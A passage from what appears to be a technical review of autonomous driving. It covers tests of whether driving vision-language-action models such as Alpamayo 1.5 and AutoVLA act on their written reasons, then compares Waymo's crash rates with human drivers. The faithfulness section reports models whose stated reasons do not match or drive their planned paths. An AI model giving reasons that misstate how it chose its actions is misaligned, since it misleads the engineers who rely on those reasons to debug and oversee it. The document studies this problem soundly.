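| No reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Reasoning, but no record of past motion | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Reasoning, but no motion or route data | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Removing the reasoning barely changed the scores, while removing the motion and route data lowered them sharply. Song and colleagues propose that the reasoning is a by-product of training rather than a step in planning.

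Separately trained models can't show whether a model that writes reasons uses them. The team therefore also replaced the decision in the complete model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The model's closed-loop score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2.

However, these scores are weak evidence against reasoning in general, because the model without images scored just as well. If a planner can score 92.5 without seeing pedestrians, reasoning about them has little chance to improve the score. The scores also cover only three seconds, and swapping the decision could change the path without changing its score.

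In another test, which doesn't depend on scores, the team mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, but kept the images unchanged. In every output they inspected, the reasoning still supported the correct direction, but the path went the other way. The text followed the images while the path followed the motion record, much as in the red-light example.

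### Editing a model's own reason

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested four existing models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. After each model wrote its reason, they edited the text and had the model plan a path from the edited version, keeping the images and other inputs the same.

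Any change of wording might shift the path a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = path shift after the edit − path shift after the paraphrase

Each shift is the average distance between the new path and the path from the original reason. If a paraphrase moves the path by 0.3 metres and a contradiction moves it by 0.9, the effect of the contradiction is the difference, 0.6 metres. The team compared these effects with the shift from blanking the cameras, which was 3.28 metres for Alpamayo 1.5. The table gives each effect as a share of the same model's camera shift. AutoVLA and ORION drove scenes from the DriveLM dataset, and the Alpamayo models drove scenes from an NVIDIA dataset.

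| Edit to the reason | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 19% | 7% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Replace it with meaningless punctuation | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Negate the decision | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |
| Rewrite the decision, such as left for right | 8% | −1% | 15% | 19% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to whether a normal text was present than to what it meant. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to only one of the three kinds of changed meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to all three, with effects 14% to 19% as large as the camera's. However, deleting its stated reason moved its path no more than rewording the reason did. The text can change Alpamayo 1.5's path, but when the text is missing, the model apparently reaches much the same decision using its other inputs.

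Whether 14% to 19% counts as weak depends on the comparison. Blanking the cameras removes all visual information, including lanes and traffic, whereas an edit changes one decision. The most effective edit moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's 6.4-second path by 2.1 metres on average. If a car travelling at 10 m/s followed a change from "keep speed" to "stop" by braking at 2 m/s², it would end 39 metres further back. Following a change from "nudge right" to "nudge left" might move its endpoint by only a metre. The average mixes such cases, so it doesn't show how often the model followed the edit.

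*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey from NVIDIA, recommends judging such tests by whether the manoeuvre changes as expected, not by exact positions. It also warns against edits that create implausible inputs. A model has probably never been trained on the word "accelerate" alongside images of a stationary queue, and ignoring the word would be good driving. Such edits therefore test how a model handles contradictions, which is only indirect evidence of how it uses its ordinary reasons.

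### Conflicting results for Alpamayo 1.5

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) inserted false reasons while Alpamayo 1.5 drove on an empty road in the CARLA simulator, where no visible obstacle could also affect its driving. When the inserted text repeatedly mentioned a car ahead, the model covered 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it did with its own reasons, and when the text mentioned a pedestrian, it covered 15 metres less. The researchers treat these differences as upper bounds, because the model was trained on real images and probably interprets CARLA's graphics poorly.

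The same study found that ORION's reasons matched its actions better than Alpamayo's did, but not because ORION acted on their meaning. One of ORION's own texts made it plan a shorter path. Shuffling the words in that text shortened the path by almost exactly as much, and replacing the text with the repeated word "depicts" shortened it by nearly twice as much.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. It reports that reasons calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration produced nearly identical paths in the same scene, and that the text had no measurable influence in any set-up. Estimates for the model therefore range from no measurable effect to a strong one. The choice of scenes may explain some of the difference, since Nguyen and colleagues found that the text's influence depended on how conspicuous the objects in the images were.

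### Removing the object that the reason names

Manalu and colleagues also erased objects that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera view, along with the objects' shadows and reflections. AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models then generated new reasons and paths from the edited images. The test covered between 104 and 164 objects per model.

None of the new reasons treated the missing object as still present, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. However, the paths did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path hardly changed.

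Removing the object comes closest of these tests to the definition of faithfulness, because it directly changes the supposed cause. The team gives examples of mismatches but no rate, so it is unclear how common they are.

### Left, right and curving roads

A simpler test edits nothing and checks whether a model that writes "left" or "right" plans a path that ends on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%). Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155 scenes (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), both close to the 50% expected by chance.

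The endpoint is a poor measure of small movements, though. Suppose a car at 10 m/s nudges half a metre to the left within its lane, on a road that curves gently to the right with a radius of 500 metres. Over 64 metres, the road moves about 4.1 metres to the right (64² / 1,000), so the path ends about 3.6 metres to the right of the car's original line of travel, and the test counts a correct nudge as a contradiction. A car that moves around an obstacle and back can also end up on either side of that line.

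This probably affects the Alpamayo models more. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths typically ended 7 metres apart, which suggests real turns, whereas Alpamayo 1.5's ended 1 centimetre apart. A result near 50% could mean either that the model's text did not affect its path or that road curvature masked small, correct movements.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) avoided the problem by having people judge whether Alpamayo 1.5's path carried out the stated manoeuvre. Of 100 reasons that were sound in themselves, 74 had a matching path. That figure includes easy statements such as keeping to the lane, so it isn't directly comparable with the 46%. All four language models they tested as automatic judges detected mismatches better when given the path's position relative to the lane as well as raw coordinates.

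AutoVLA's 93% agreement between text and path can't be due mainly to the path following the text, because inserting a decision from another scene moved the path by only 0.5% of the camera effect. The two can also agree because both copy the driving instruction AutoVLA receives, such as an instruction to turn left.

### Uses for reasons that may not be faithful

A car isn't dangerous just because its model's stated reasons don't explain its driving, and reasons that do affect the driving can make it worse. On one of the Uber team's empty routes, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there and got stuck in all four trials. When the researchers replaced its text with a reason to accelerate, it finished the route every time.

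Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasons may be most useful as a "training-time scaffold", which improves the network even if the finished model writes nothing. Results in *Alpamayo-R1* partly support this. In difficult scenes, a version trained with reasons had a lower minADE (0.87 metres) than one trained on paths alone (0.99 metres). In 75 AlpaSim scenarios it left the road 11% of the time instead of 17%, although the distance it drove between at-fault incidents hardly changed. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of training on reasons from the effect of writing them while driving. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text barely changed its path, which also fits the scaffold idea, but that test measured how far the path moved, not whether it got worse.

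Reasons could also help catch errors, even if they didn't influence the model's path. If the reason and the path disagree, at least one of them is worth checking. In the sample of 100 sound reasons from Yu and colleagues, 7 of the 26 paths that didn't match the reason were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 that did (3%). An alarm that detected mismatches perfectly would have caught 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and raised 19 false alarms.

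Such an alarm works only if the model's stated reasons are sound. The annotators rejected a third of the 150 reasons in the full sample, mostly for relying on something that the images didn't support. Only 16 of the 42 reasons for lane changes were sound. The annotators removed the unsound reasons before measuring mismatches, but no one would do this for a car on the road.

Unfaithful reasons can lead engineers to debug the wrong part of the system. In the red-light example, an engineer who believed the model's stated reason would conclude that the model responds to traffic lights. After the car ran the second light, they might add more pictures of red lights to the training data, even though the fault was that the path depended on past braking.

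### Training for faithfulness

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. On 200 scenes, they compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned better paths even where its reasons had stayed the same or got worse.

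They then trained a planner to write a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before its path. A critic called Pinocchio checks five links:

- the images support the description
- the description supports the justification
- the justification supports the decision
- the path carries out the decision
- the path fits the justification

During reinforcement learning, the planner earned rewards for links that held and for staying close to the human driver's path. The table gives results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, where the planner had not trained.

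| Reward | Outputs judged consistent overall | ADE |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Path error only | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Path error and agreement with reference reasons | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Path error and Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Pinocchio scored 18 points higher on consistency than training on path error alone, but its displacement error was about 4% higher. It scored only four points higher on consistency than training with a reward for matching reference reasons. Some of that four-point lead may reflect Gemini's biases, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both supplied the labels Pinocchio learned from and judged the final results. In a separate check, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of judgements, depending on which link was being judged.

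The team also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The new planner's stated reason and path were both appropriate to the hazard in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper describes this difference of about two scenes as a 1.6-fold improvement, but both planners failed in more than 90% of the scenes.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it. A network could satisfy all five links and still compute its path without using the text.

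### Giving stated facts a fixed role

Another approach is to build the system so that a model's statements have a known effect on the driving. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (November 2026), Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues left an existing planner unchanged and had a separate vision-language model fill in a fact sheet about each scene. The sheet covers the traffic light, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the free distance and other road users. A simple program rejects any candidate path that contradicts the sheet, such as one that crosses the stop line at a red light.

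On navhard, the fact check raised the planner's EPDMS from 41.2 to 43.6. To test whether the facts caused the gain, the team ran a control that switched to the next-best path in the same scenes without using any facts. The fact check beat the control by 2.0 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.1 to 4.2, so the facts may have contributed nothing. With exact facts taken from maps and labels, the lead was 3.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.6). Accurate facts can therefore improve this planner, but a car on the road has to rely on the facts its model reports.

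How the facts are supplied may also matter. Two small learned networks that received the same sheet as an input drove no better than they did without it. Both were weak planners to begin with, so a better design might still benefit. A much larger gain came from a memory of the previous plan and a network that scores candidate paths, which together raised the score to 51.8 without using any stated facts.

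The stated reasons for the fact check's changes are faithful, because the program records which fact removed each path. The facts themselves can still be false, and the simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40% of the 1,221 changes on navhard.

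## Crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers

Unlike most of the tests described so far, a crash record covers the whole system on public roads. Researchers express it as a rate:

crash rate = fleet vehicles involved in crashes / millions of miles the fleet drove

A crash count means little without the number of miles driven. KFI AM 640's *Robotaxi Accidents Rise In L.A., Data Show Safer Driving* (2026) gives 219 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to early October. If the cars drove, for example, 20 million miles in 2025 and 30 million in those months of 2026, the crash rate would have fallen from about 11 to 6.2 per million miles, even though headlines reported a rise in crashes.

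### What has to match

A fleet's rate and a human rate are comparable only if both count the same kind of event under the same conditions.

- **Unit.** A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. According to Waymo, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That makes 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet counts its own vehicles, so 3.3 is the right comparison. The other figure would make a perfectly average fleet look almost 80% worse than average.
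- **Roads.** A fleet that stays off freeways needs a human rate that leaves them out too.
- **Places.** Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles for the parts of San Francisco where its cars drive, and at 1.95 for Phoenix.
- **Years.** Traffic, enforcement and the cars themselves change, so a human rate from 2021 may not hold for 2024.
- **Severity.** A scratched bumper and a broken leg shouldn't count as the same event.
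- **Reporting rules.** Companies have to report contacts that a human driver would never mention to the police. About a third of human injury crashes go unreported.

The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), published in 2025, sets out these requirements and ways to meet them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) highlights its requirement that crash outcomes and mileage cover the same geography, road types and operating conditions. The checklist also recommends using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. A gain of 250,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by 50% if the starting point is 250,000 miles per crash, but by only 25% if it is 750,000.

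Waymo's researchers wrote the checklist with others, including two of the three people who conducted the main outside study of Waymo's record. That study and Waymo's own analyses therefore share some ideas about method.

### The federal reporting order

The crash data in these studies come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required the companies it names to report crashes in which automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For driverless systems, early versions of the order covered any physical contact that caused any damage.

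NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) raised the threshold for reporting crashes, effective 16 June 2025. A company must still report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For systems at Level 3 and above, the same deadline applies if a vehicle is towed away. Those systems' other crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved.

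If a delivery van scrapes a stationary robotaxi and does $400 of damage, the robotaxi company no longer has to report it, though it still must if the robotaxi scrapes the van. The number of monthly reports may therefore fall around June 2025 even if the cars' driving hasn't changed.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order is meant to help the agency find defects. In its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that companies do not have to disclose their mileage or fleet size, so the crash counts are not adjusted for either. Several organisations asked for changes to the order in 2026. NHTSA replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that the order was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It declined to add mileage to the required data, though it can still request mileage in an investigation. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

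### Reading 736 incidents by hand

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to make these reports comparable with police records. They work for or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research body that also runs crash tests. They began with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped 241 of these, mainly because the incident happened off public roads, the automation was not driving, or the incident did not qualify as a crash.

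Three researchers read the company's narrative for each of the remaining 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They tried to ignore the car's costly sensors and the company name on its door. They always counted an incident as reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually not if a person complained of pain and left the scene. At least two of the researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where no two did.

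They judged 80 incidents reportable and 79 possibly reportable. Together these make 159, or 22%, and the study counts all of them. Waymo accounted for 89, of which 64 happened with no human driver in the car. Waymo had driven 49.957 million driverless miles in the period, so

Waymo's rate = 64 / 49.957 = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements over 221,992 million miles in the same urban areas and years, again without freeways:

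human rate = 901,525 / 221,992 = 4.06 per million miles

The ratio is 1.28 / 4.06 = 0.32, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. With only 64 crashes, chance could have changed the result noticeably. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96/√64), which is 1.28 (the match with Waymo's rate is a coincidence), gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40, or a reduction of 60% to 75%. Teoh and colleagues report the same interval. This calculation leaves out random error in the human count, which hardly matters because that count is so large.

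| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin figure is based on two crashes. Human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance, and two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times it. In San Francisco the interval runs from roughly 4% to 56% below the human rate, so the advantage there is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

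Pooling the cities had little effect on the total, even though Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix and the human miles came largely from Phoenix and Los Angeles. If human drivers had covered Waymo's miles in each city at that city's crash rate, they would have had 192 crashes, and Waymo had 67% fewer. The Phoenix data may slightly overstate Waymo's advantage, because Arizona's threshold for police-reported crashes was $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in the other states.

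### How much depends on the judgement

The researchers call the subjective reading of narratives perhaps their chief limitation, and the result does depend on it.

| Driverless Waymo incidents counted | Number | Rate per million miles | Compared with 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident in the cleaned sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Reportable and possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
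| Clearly reportable only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Comparing the top row with police records would clearly be wrong, but the public data make it an easy mistake. In the correct comparison, driverless cars and human drivers would have equal crash rates only if 203 of the 372 incidents were serious enough to report. The researchers judged that 64 were, so they would have to have misjudged many incidents for the conclusion to reverse.

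Teoh and colleagues also checked their coding against signs of police involvement in the reports. Police were involved in 68% of the clearly reportable incidents, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. They infer that their count is, if anything, too high, but the check doesn't show this, because the last group is by far the largest. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's 372 driverless incidents, police were involved in about 83 of them, more than the 64 in the study, and Waymo's rate would be 59% lower instead of 68%. The figure of 83 could easily be too high, because police may come to a robotaxi's minor scrape when they wouldn't for another car's, and they don't always file a report.

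Waymo's advantage seems to vary by type of crash. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below the human one. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times, 40% below the human rate, but the interval extends just past zero difference, so Waymo's cars may be hit from behind as often as human-driven ones. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than the human rate would predict, but far too few to interpret.

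The study's interpretation of the incidents is independent, but Waymo wrote its own crash reports and supplied the mileage. NHTSA's reporting order covers the crash reports but not the mileage. A company that reports untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, and NHTSA acted against Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, for failing to report a pedestrian crash fully.

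### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo's researchers have published several analyses of the same kind. Their 2025 paper, which covers 56.7 million driverless miles, also supplied the IIHS study's mileage. In that paper, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, 92% fewer involving pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In the latest figures, which cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026, they had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than the benchmark, and 82% fewer in which any vehicle's airbag deployed.

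The injury result looks like a close match with the IIHS study's, but the rates behind the percentages differ greatly.

| Injury crashes | IIHS study, 2021–2024 | Waymo, through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars, per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers, per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Difference | −81% | −82% |

Waymo counts every crash with an alleged injury, however slight, while Teoh and colleagues left out those they thought nobody would report. Waymo's method gives a higher figure for its cars. For human drivers, Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so it divides the recorded rate by 0.68. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

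Both adjustments are reasonable, and both make Waymo look better. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 82% reduction becomes 74%. The location weighting has its greatest effect in San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark is about 4.6 injury crashes per million miles even without the correction for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, averaged over an urban area that includes Oakland and the surrounding towns. Waymo's cars stayed mostly in the city during the IIHS study, so the wider average is probably too low for them. Waymo's location weighting addresses that problem, but nobody has directly measured how often human drivers would crash on exactly the same trips.

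Airbag deployments are the cleaner measure because they don't depend on whether someone complains of pain, and Waymo doesn't adjust the figures for unreported crashes. Waymo's rate of airbag deployments is still 82% lower than that of human drivers.

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human benchmark, a difference of 55 crashes. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99%. The count may rise, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time. Each additional crash would lower the reduction by almost two percentage points.

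Earlier updates gave reductions of 92% at about 170 million miles (Waymo) and 94% at 220 million (Waymo (2026)). The later figures include the earlier miles, so they do not independently confirm the earlier results.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

People most want to know about deaths, which are much rarer than injuries. About 100 people a day die on US roads, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*. With 3.2 trillion miles driven a year, that is a little more than 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. A round figure of 1.2 makes the arithmetic easier.

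If a fleet has a true death rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives m miles without a death is e^(−rm). To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, a death-free record has to be so long that a fleet with the human rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

e^(−rm) = 0.05, so m = 3.0 / r = 3.0 / 0.000000012 = 250 million miles

Each death raises the number of miles the fleet must drive, to about 395 million after one death and about 525 million after two. A good system can also fail the test by chance. A fleet with a death rate one-fifth that of human drivers has only a 55% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death.

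The number of miles needed also depends heavily on the benchmark. The figure of 1.2 counts deaths on all roads. In the urban areas covered by the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Against that rate, a fleet would need only 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

The reports that Teoh and colleagues analysed included no fatal crashes, from Waymo or any other company. (Uber's test vehicle had killed a pedestrian in 2018, before the order existed.) But human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.1 fatal crashes on average over Waymo's 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of none, so Waymo's record was weak evidence that its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

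Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths, saying it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its serious category includes deaths, so at most three of its crashes through June 2026 were fatal, excluding those of unknown severity. Human drivers, at 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, would have had six over the same distance. Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate with 95% confidence if it had none or one, but not if it had two or three. The public figures therefore don't establish whether its rate is lower, though a separate count would largely settle the question.

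Indirect evidence favours Waymo. Its record contains few of the serious crashes that cause most deaths. The company also simulated fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results have the usual weaknesses of simulation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reviews ways to reduce the distance cars must drive to demonstrate safety statistically, and concludes that some road testing will probably still be needed.

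### Freeways and slow streets

Neither comparison covers freeways. Waymo's cars did not use them without a driver during the IIHS study, and Waymo still compares only surface streets because, it says, it has too few freeway miles. Teoh and colleagues also excluded freeways from the human figures, so the comparison is fair for the streets it covers. But 22% of human police-reported crashes in these areas happen on freeways, and results from surface streets cannot be applied to roads where a stopped car faces traffic at 110 km/h.

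Waymo's crashes also tended to happen on slower streets than human drivers' crashes. Roads with a speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less accounted for 48% of Waymo's crashes but only 8% of human ones. None of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit above 45 mph, compared with at least 20% of human crashes. If Waymo drove more on slow streets, some of its advantage in injuries may come from lower speeds. The researchers couldn't adjust for this because no mileage figures by speed limit exist. Waymo's location weighting may capture part of the effect, but not differences between a main road and the side street next to it.

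### Cars with nobody inside

Of the 64 driverless-car crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo. An empty car has no driver or passenger to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the car drives no better.

The study's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of empty cars. Of the 33 occupied cars, 15 (45%) were in crashes that involved an injury or unknown severity, compared with 6 of the 31 empty ones (19%). If the share had been 45% for the empty cars too, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21, and Waymo's rate on this measure would be 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. Empty cars therefore account for perhaps nine percentage points of the difference, if the two groups' crashes were otherwise alike. The airbag measure avoids this problem because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

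Robotaxis also add traffic when they drive without passengers. If their injury-crash rate is 82% below the human rate, injury crashes would rise overall only if each human-driven mile were replaced by more than 5.5 robotaxi miles. Waymo says that its service would have to increase total mileage by more than 80%, a much lower threshold than its own figures imply if its trips replace human-driven ones.

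### The average driver is sometimes drunk

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues defend it as a measure of how people actually drive, but note that it doesn't measure how well they could. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a ride with a sober friend needs to know how the robotaxi compares with people driving as well as they can.

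No one knows how many miles drunk drivers cover, so researchers can't calculate the sober rate directly. If impaired drivers covered 2% of the miles and crashed ten times as often as everyone else, they would have 20 crashes for every 98 by unimpaired drivers. Removing them and their miles would lower the benchmark from 4.06 to about 3.4, and Waymo's rate would then be 63% lower than the benchmark instead of 68%. The unimpaired rate would have to be 1.28, less than a third of the average, to cancel Waymo's advantage.

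Human drivers in newer cars are another tougher benchmark. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, which found that its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human drivers in recent models.

Waymo also compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is always looking at the hazard. It uses this model to test collision avoidance. It has no crash rate for such drivers, because real drivers are unimpaired and looking at the hazard only some of the time, and no one records when.

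### Companies that publish no mileage

All of this concerns only Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that other companies don't volunteer their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates.

Cruise's crash count is public, but without the number of miles its cars drove, it can't show whether they crashed more or less often than human drivers. In the IIHS data, Cruise had 32 reportable or possibly reportable driverless crashes in San Francisco, and Waymo had 25. At the human rate of 2.4 crashes per million miles, a fleet would have 32 crashes in about 13 million miles. The same 32 crashes would be more than twice the human rate over 5 million miles, but only a third of it over 40 million.

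The IIHS researchers want companies to report mileage by month, place and type of operation. Waymo supports an industry-wide reporting system that would include airbag deployments and a scale of injuries, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record*. Disclosure benefits companies with good records, while the present rules favor those with bad ones. A company that doesn't disclose its data may still have a good record, but the evidence covers only Waymo's cars, so it doesn't show that driverless cars in general are safer than human drivers.

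### A child in a school zone

In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, opened an inquiry into a Waymo car that had hit a nine-year-old in a school zone. The child had minor injuries.

Waymo's figures through June 2026 include 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected from the human benchmark. This is strong evidence that its cars hit pedestrians less often than human drivers do. This collision adds only one crash to the total, which hardly changes the comparison.

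But the total doesn't measure how well the car drove. Suppose a child near a school runs out from behind a parked vehicle 8 metres ahead. A car travelling at 40 km/h that starts to brake after 0.3 seconds, at 7 m/s², hits the child at about 27 km/h. At 25 km/h, with the same reaction time and braking, it stops after 5.5 metres. The collision at 40 km/h came from the car's choice of speed, so working on a faster reaction would be a mistake.

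Investigators can use the car's recordings to establish when the child first came into the sensors' view, when the software recognised a person, whether it had recognised the school zone, and whether the car braked as hard as it could. They may also be able to trace which component was at fault. Since all the cars in the fleet share the same software, one minor injury may justify a change to every car. An investigation can't show how common such collisions are, so its findings should be read alongside the crash rate.

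### Whose record is it?

The IIHS result is good evidence about Waymo's cars up to 2024, but it may not apply to Waymo's present architecture, which has a foundation model behind the driver. The miles in the study end in December 2024, and Waymo described this architecture a year later. Some of its parts may have been in the cars for longer, but Waymo doesn't say which software was used for which miles.

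The Center for Auto Safety's podcast *Autonomously Unsafe?* (2026) relays criticisms that Waymo's statistics exclude crashes with pedestrians and cyclists and that they rely on outdated configurations. The first criticism is wrong, since Waymo lists both kinds of crash. The second has more substance, because Waymo combines all its driverless miles, regardless of which release was in use. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by release would leave too little data for each one.

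Waymo's published totals make it possible to estimate the injury-crash rate for one three-month period. By the end of March 2026, after about 220 million miles, Waymo's cars had had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The cumulative figure was still 82% three months and 51 million miles later. If the benchmark stayed steady, the rate in those three months must have been roughly 80% to 85% below it, allowing for rounding. That estimate rests on about 35 injury crashes, so it could be off by about six percentage points either way by chance. Waymo could therefore publish useful injury rates for separate periods or major releases, but not useful rates for serious injuries or deaths.

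All of those 51 million miles came after Waymo's description, so they are the best available evidence about the newer design. The crash record over those miles shows no sign that the cars became worse at avoiding injuries. How far this record applies to the next release is a separate question.

Even Waymo's recent miles don't show how much of its crash record is due to the foundation model rather than the rest of the system. That would take a comparison of similar fleets with and without the model, which Waymo has not published. Its record is even weaker evidence about designs such as Alpamayo, where a vision-language-action model plans the path itself. No one has published the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate for such a car.

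## Interventions, traffic violations and other events short of a crash

A fleet may have to drive hundreds of millions of miles before anyone can compare its fatality rate with that of human drivers. Developers and regulators therefore also count more frequent events, such as a person taking the wheel or a car blocking a road. These counts help judge safety only if they rise and fall with the number of people hurt, and the evidence for that is uneven.

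| Measure | What it should predict | Evidence of a link to injury |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements (a person takes over, or the automation shuts off) | Crashes the car would have had without a supervisor | Individual crashes after a shutdown |
| Near misses (short time to collision, hard braking) | Collisions | Some, mostly from human drivers and from rear-end crashes |
| Traffic violations | Collisions with people who rely on the rule | Mainly the obvious danger of the act |
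| Blocked roads | Delays to emergency crews, stranded passengers | Cases of obstruction, but no injury rate |
| Calls for remote help | Situations the system can't handle | Weak, since a car that misreads a scene may not call |

### Takeovers and the new California rules

The disengagement rate is the number of disengagements divided by the miles driven with the automation on. Some disengagements end in a crash. In October 2021, small rounding errors caused the driving system in a test car from the developer Pony.AI to shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

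The intervention rate depends on the test drivers and the roads as well as the software. A company can lower it without changing the software by telling drivers to wait longer before they step in, or by testing on quieter streets.

The rules California adopted on 28 April 2026 no longer require companies testing automated cars to file disengagement reports. Companies must now report their mileage, cars that get stuck, hard braking, and each time a test driver takes over because of a "system failure", which the rules define as a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably.

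That wording may leave out the errors that matter most in a foundation model. Suppose the network steers towards a row of cones while every component is working, and the test driver grabs the wheel. The old rule counted this takeover because safety required it. Under the new rule, a company could argue that it doesn't count because nothing malfunctioned. But the new definition also covers "degraded" performance, so whether the takeover counts depends on how the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) interprets that term.

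### Why supervised miles can mislead

A crash record from supervised driving measures the person and the system together. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles, the supervisor catches 99.9% of these errors, and every error that gets through causes a crash:

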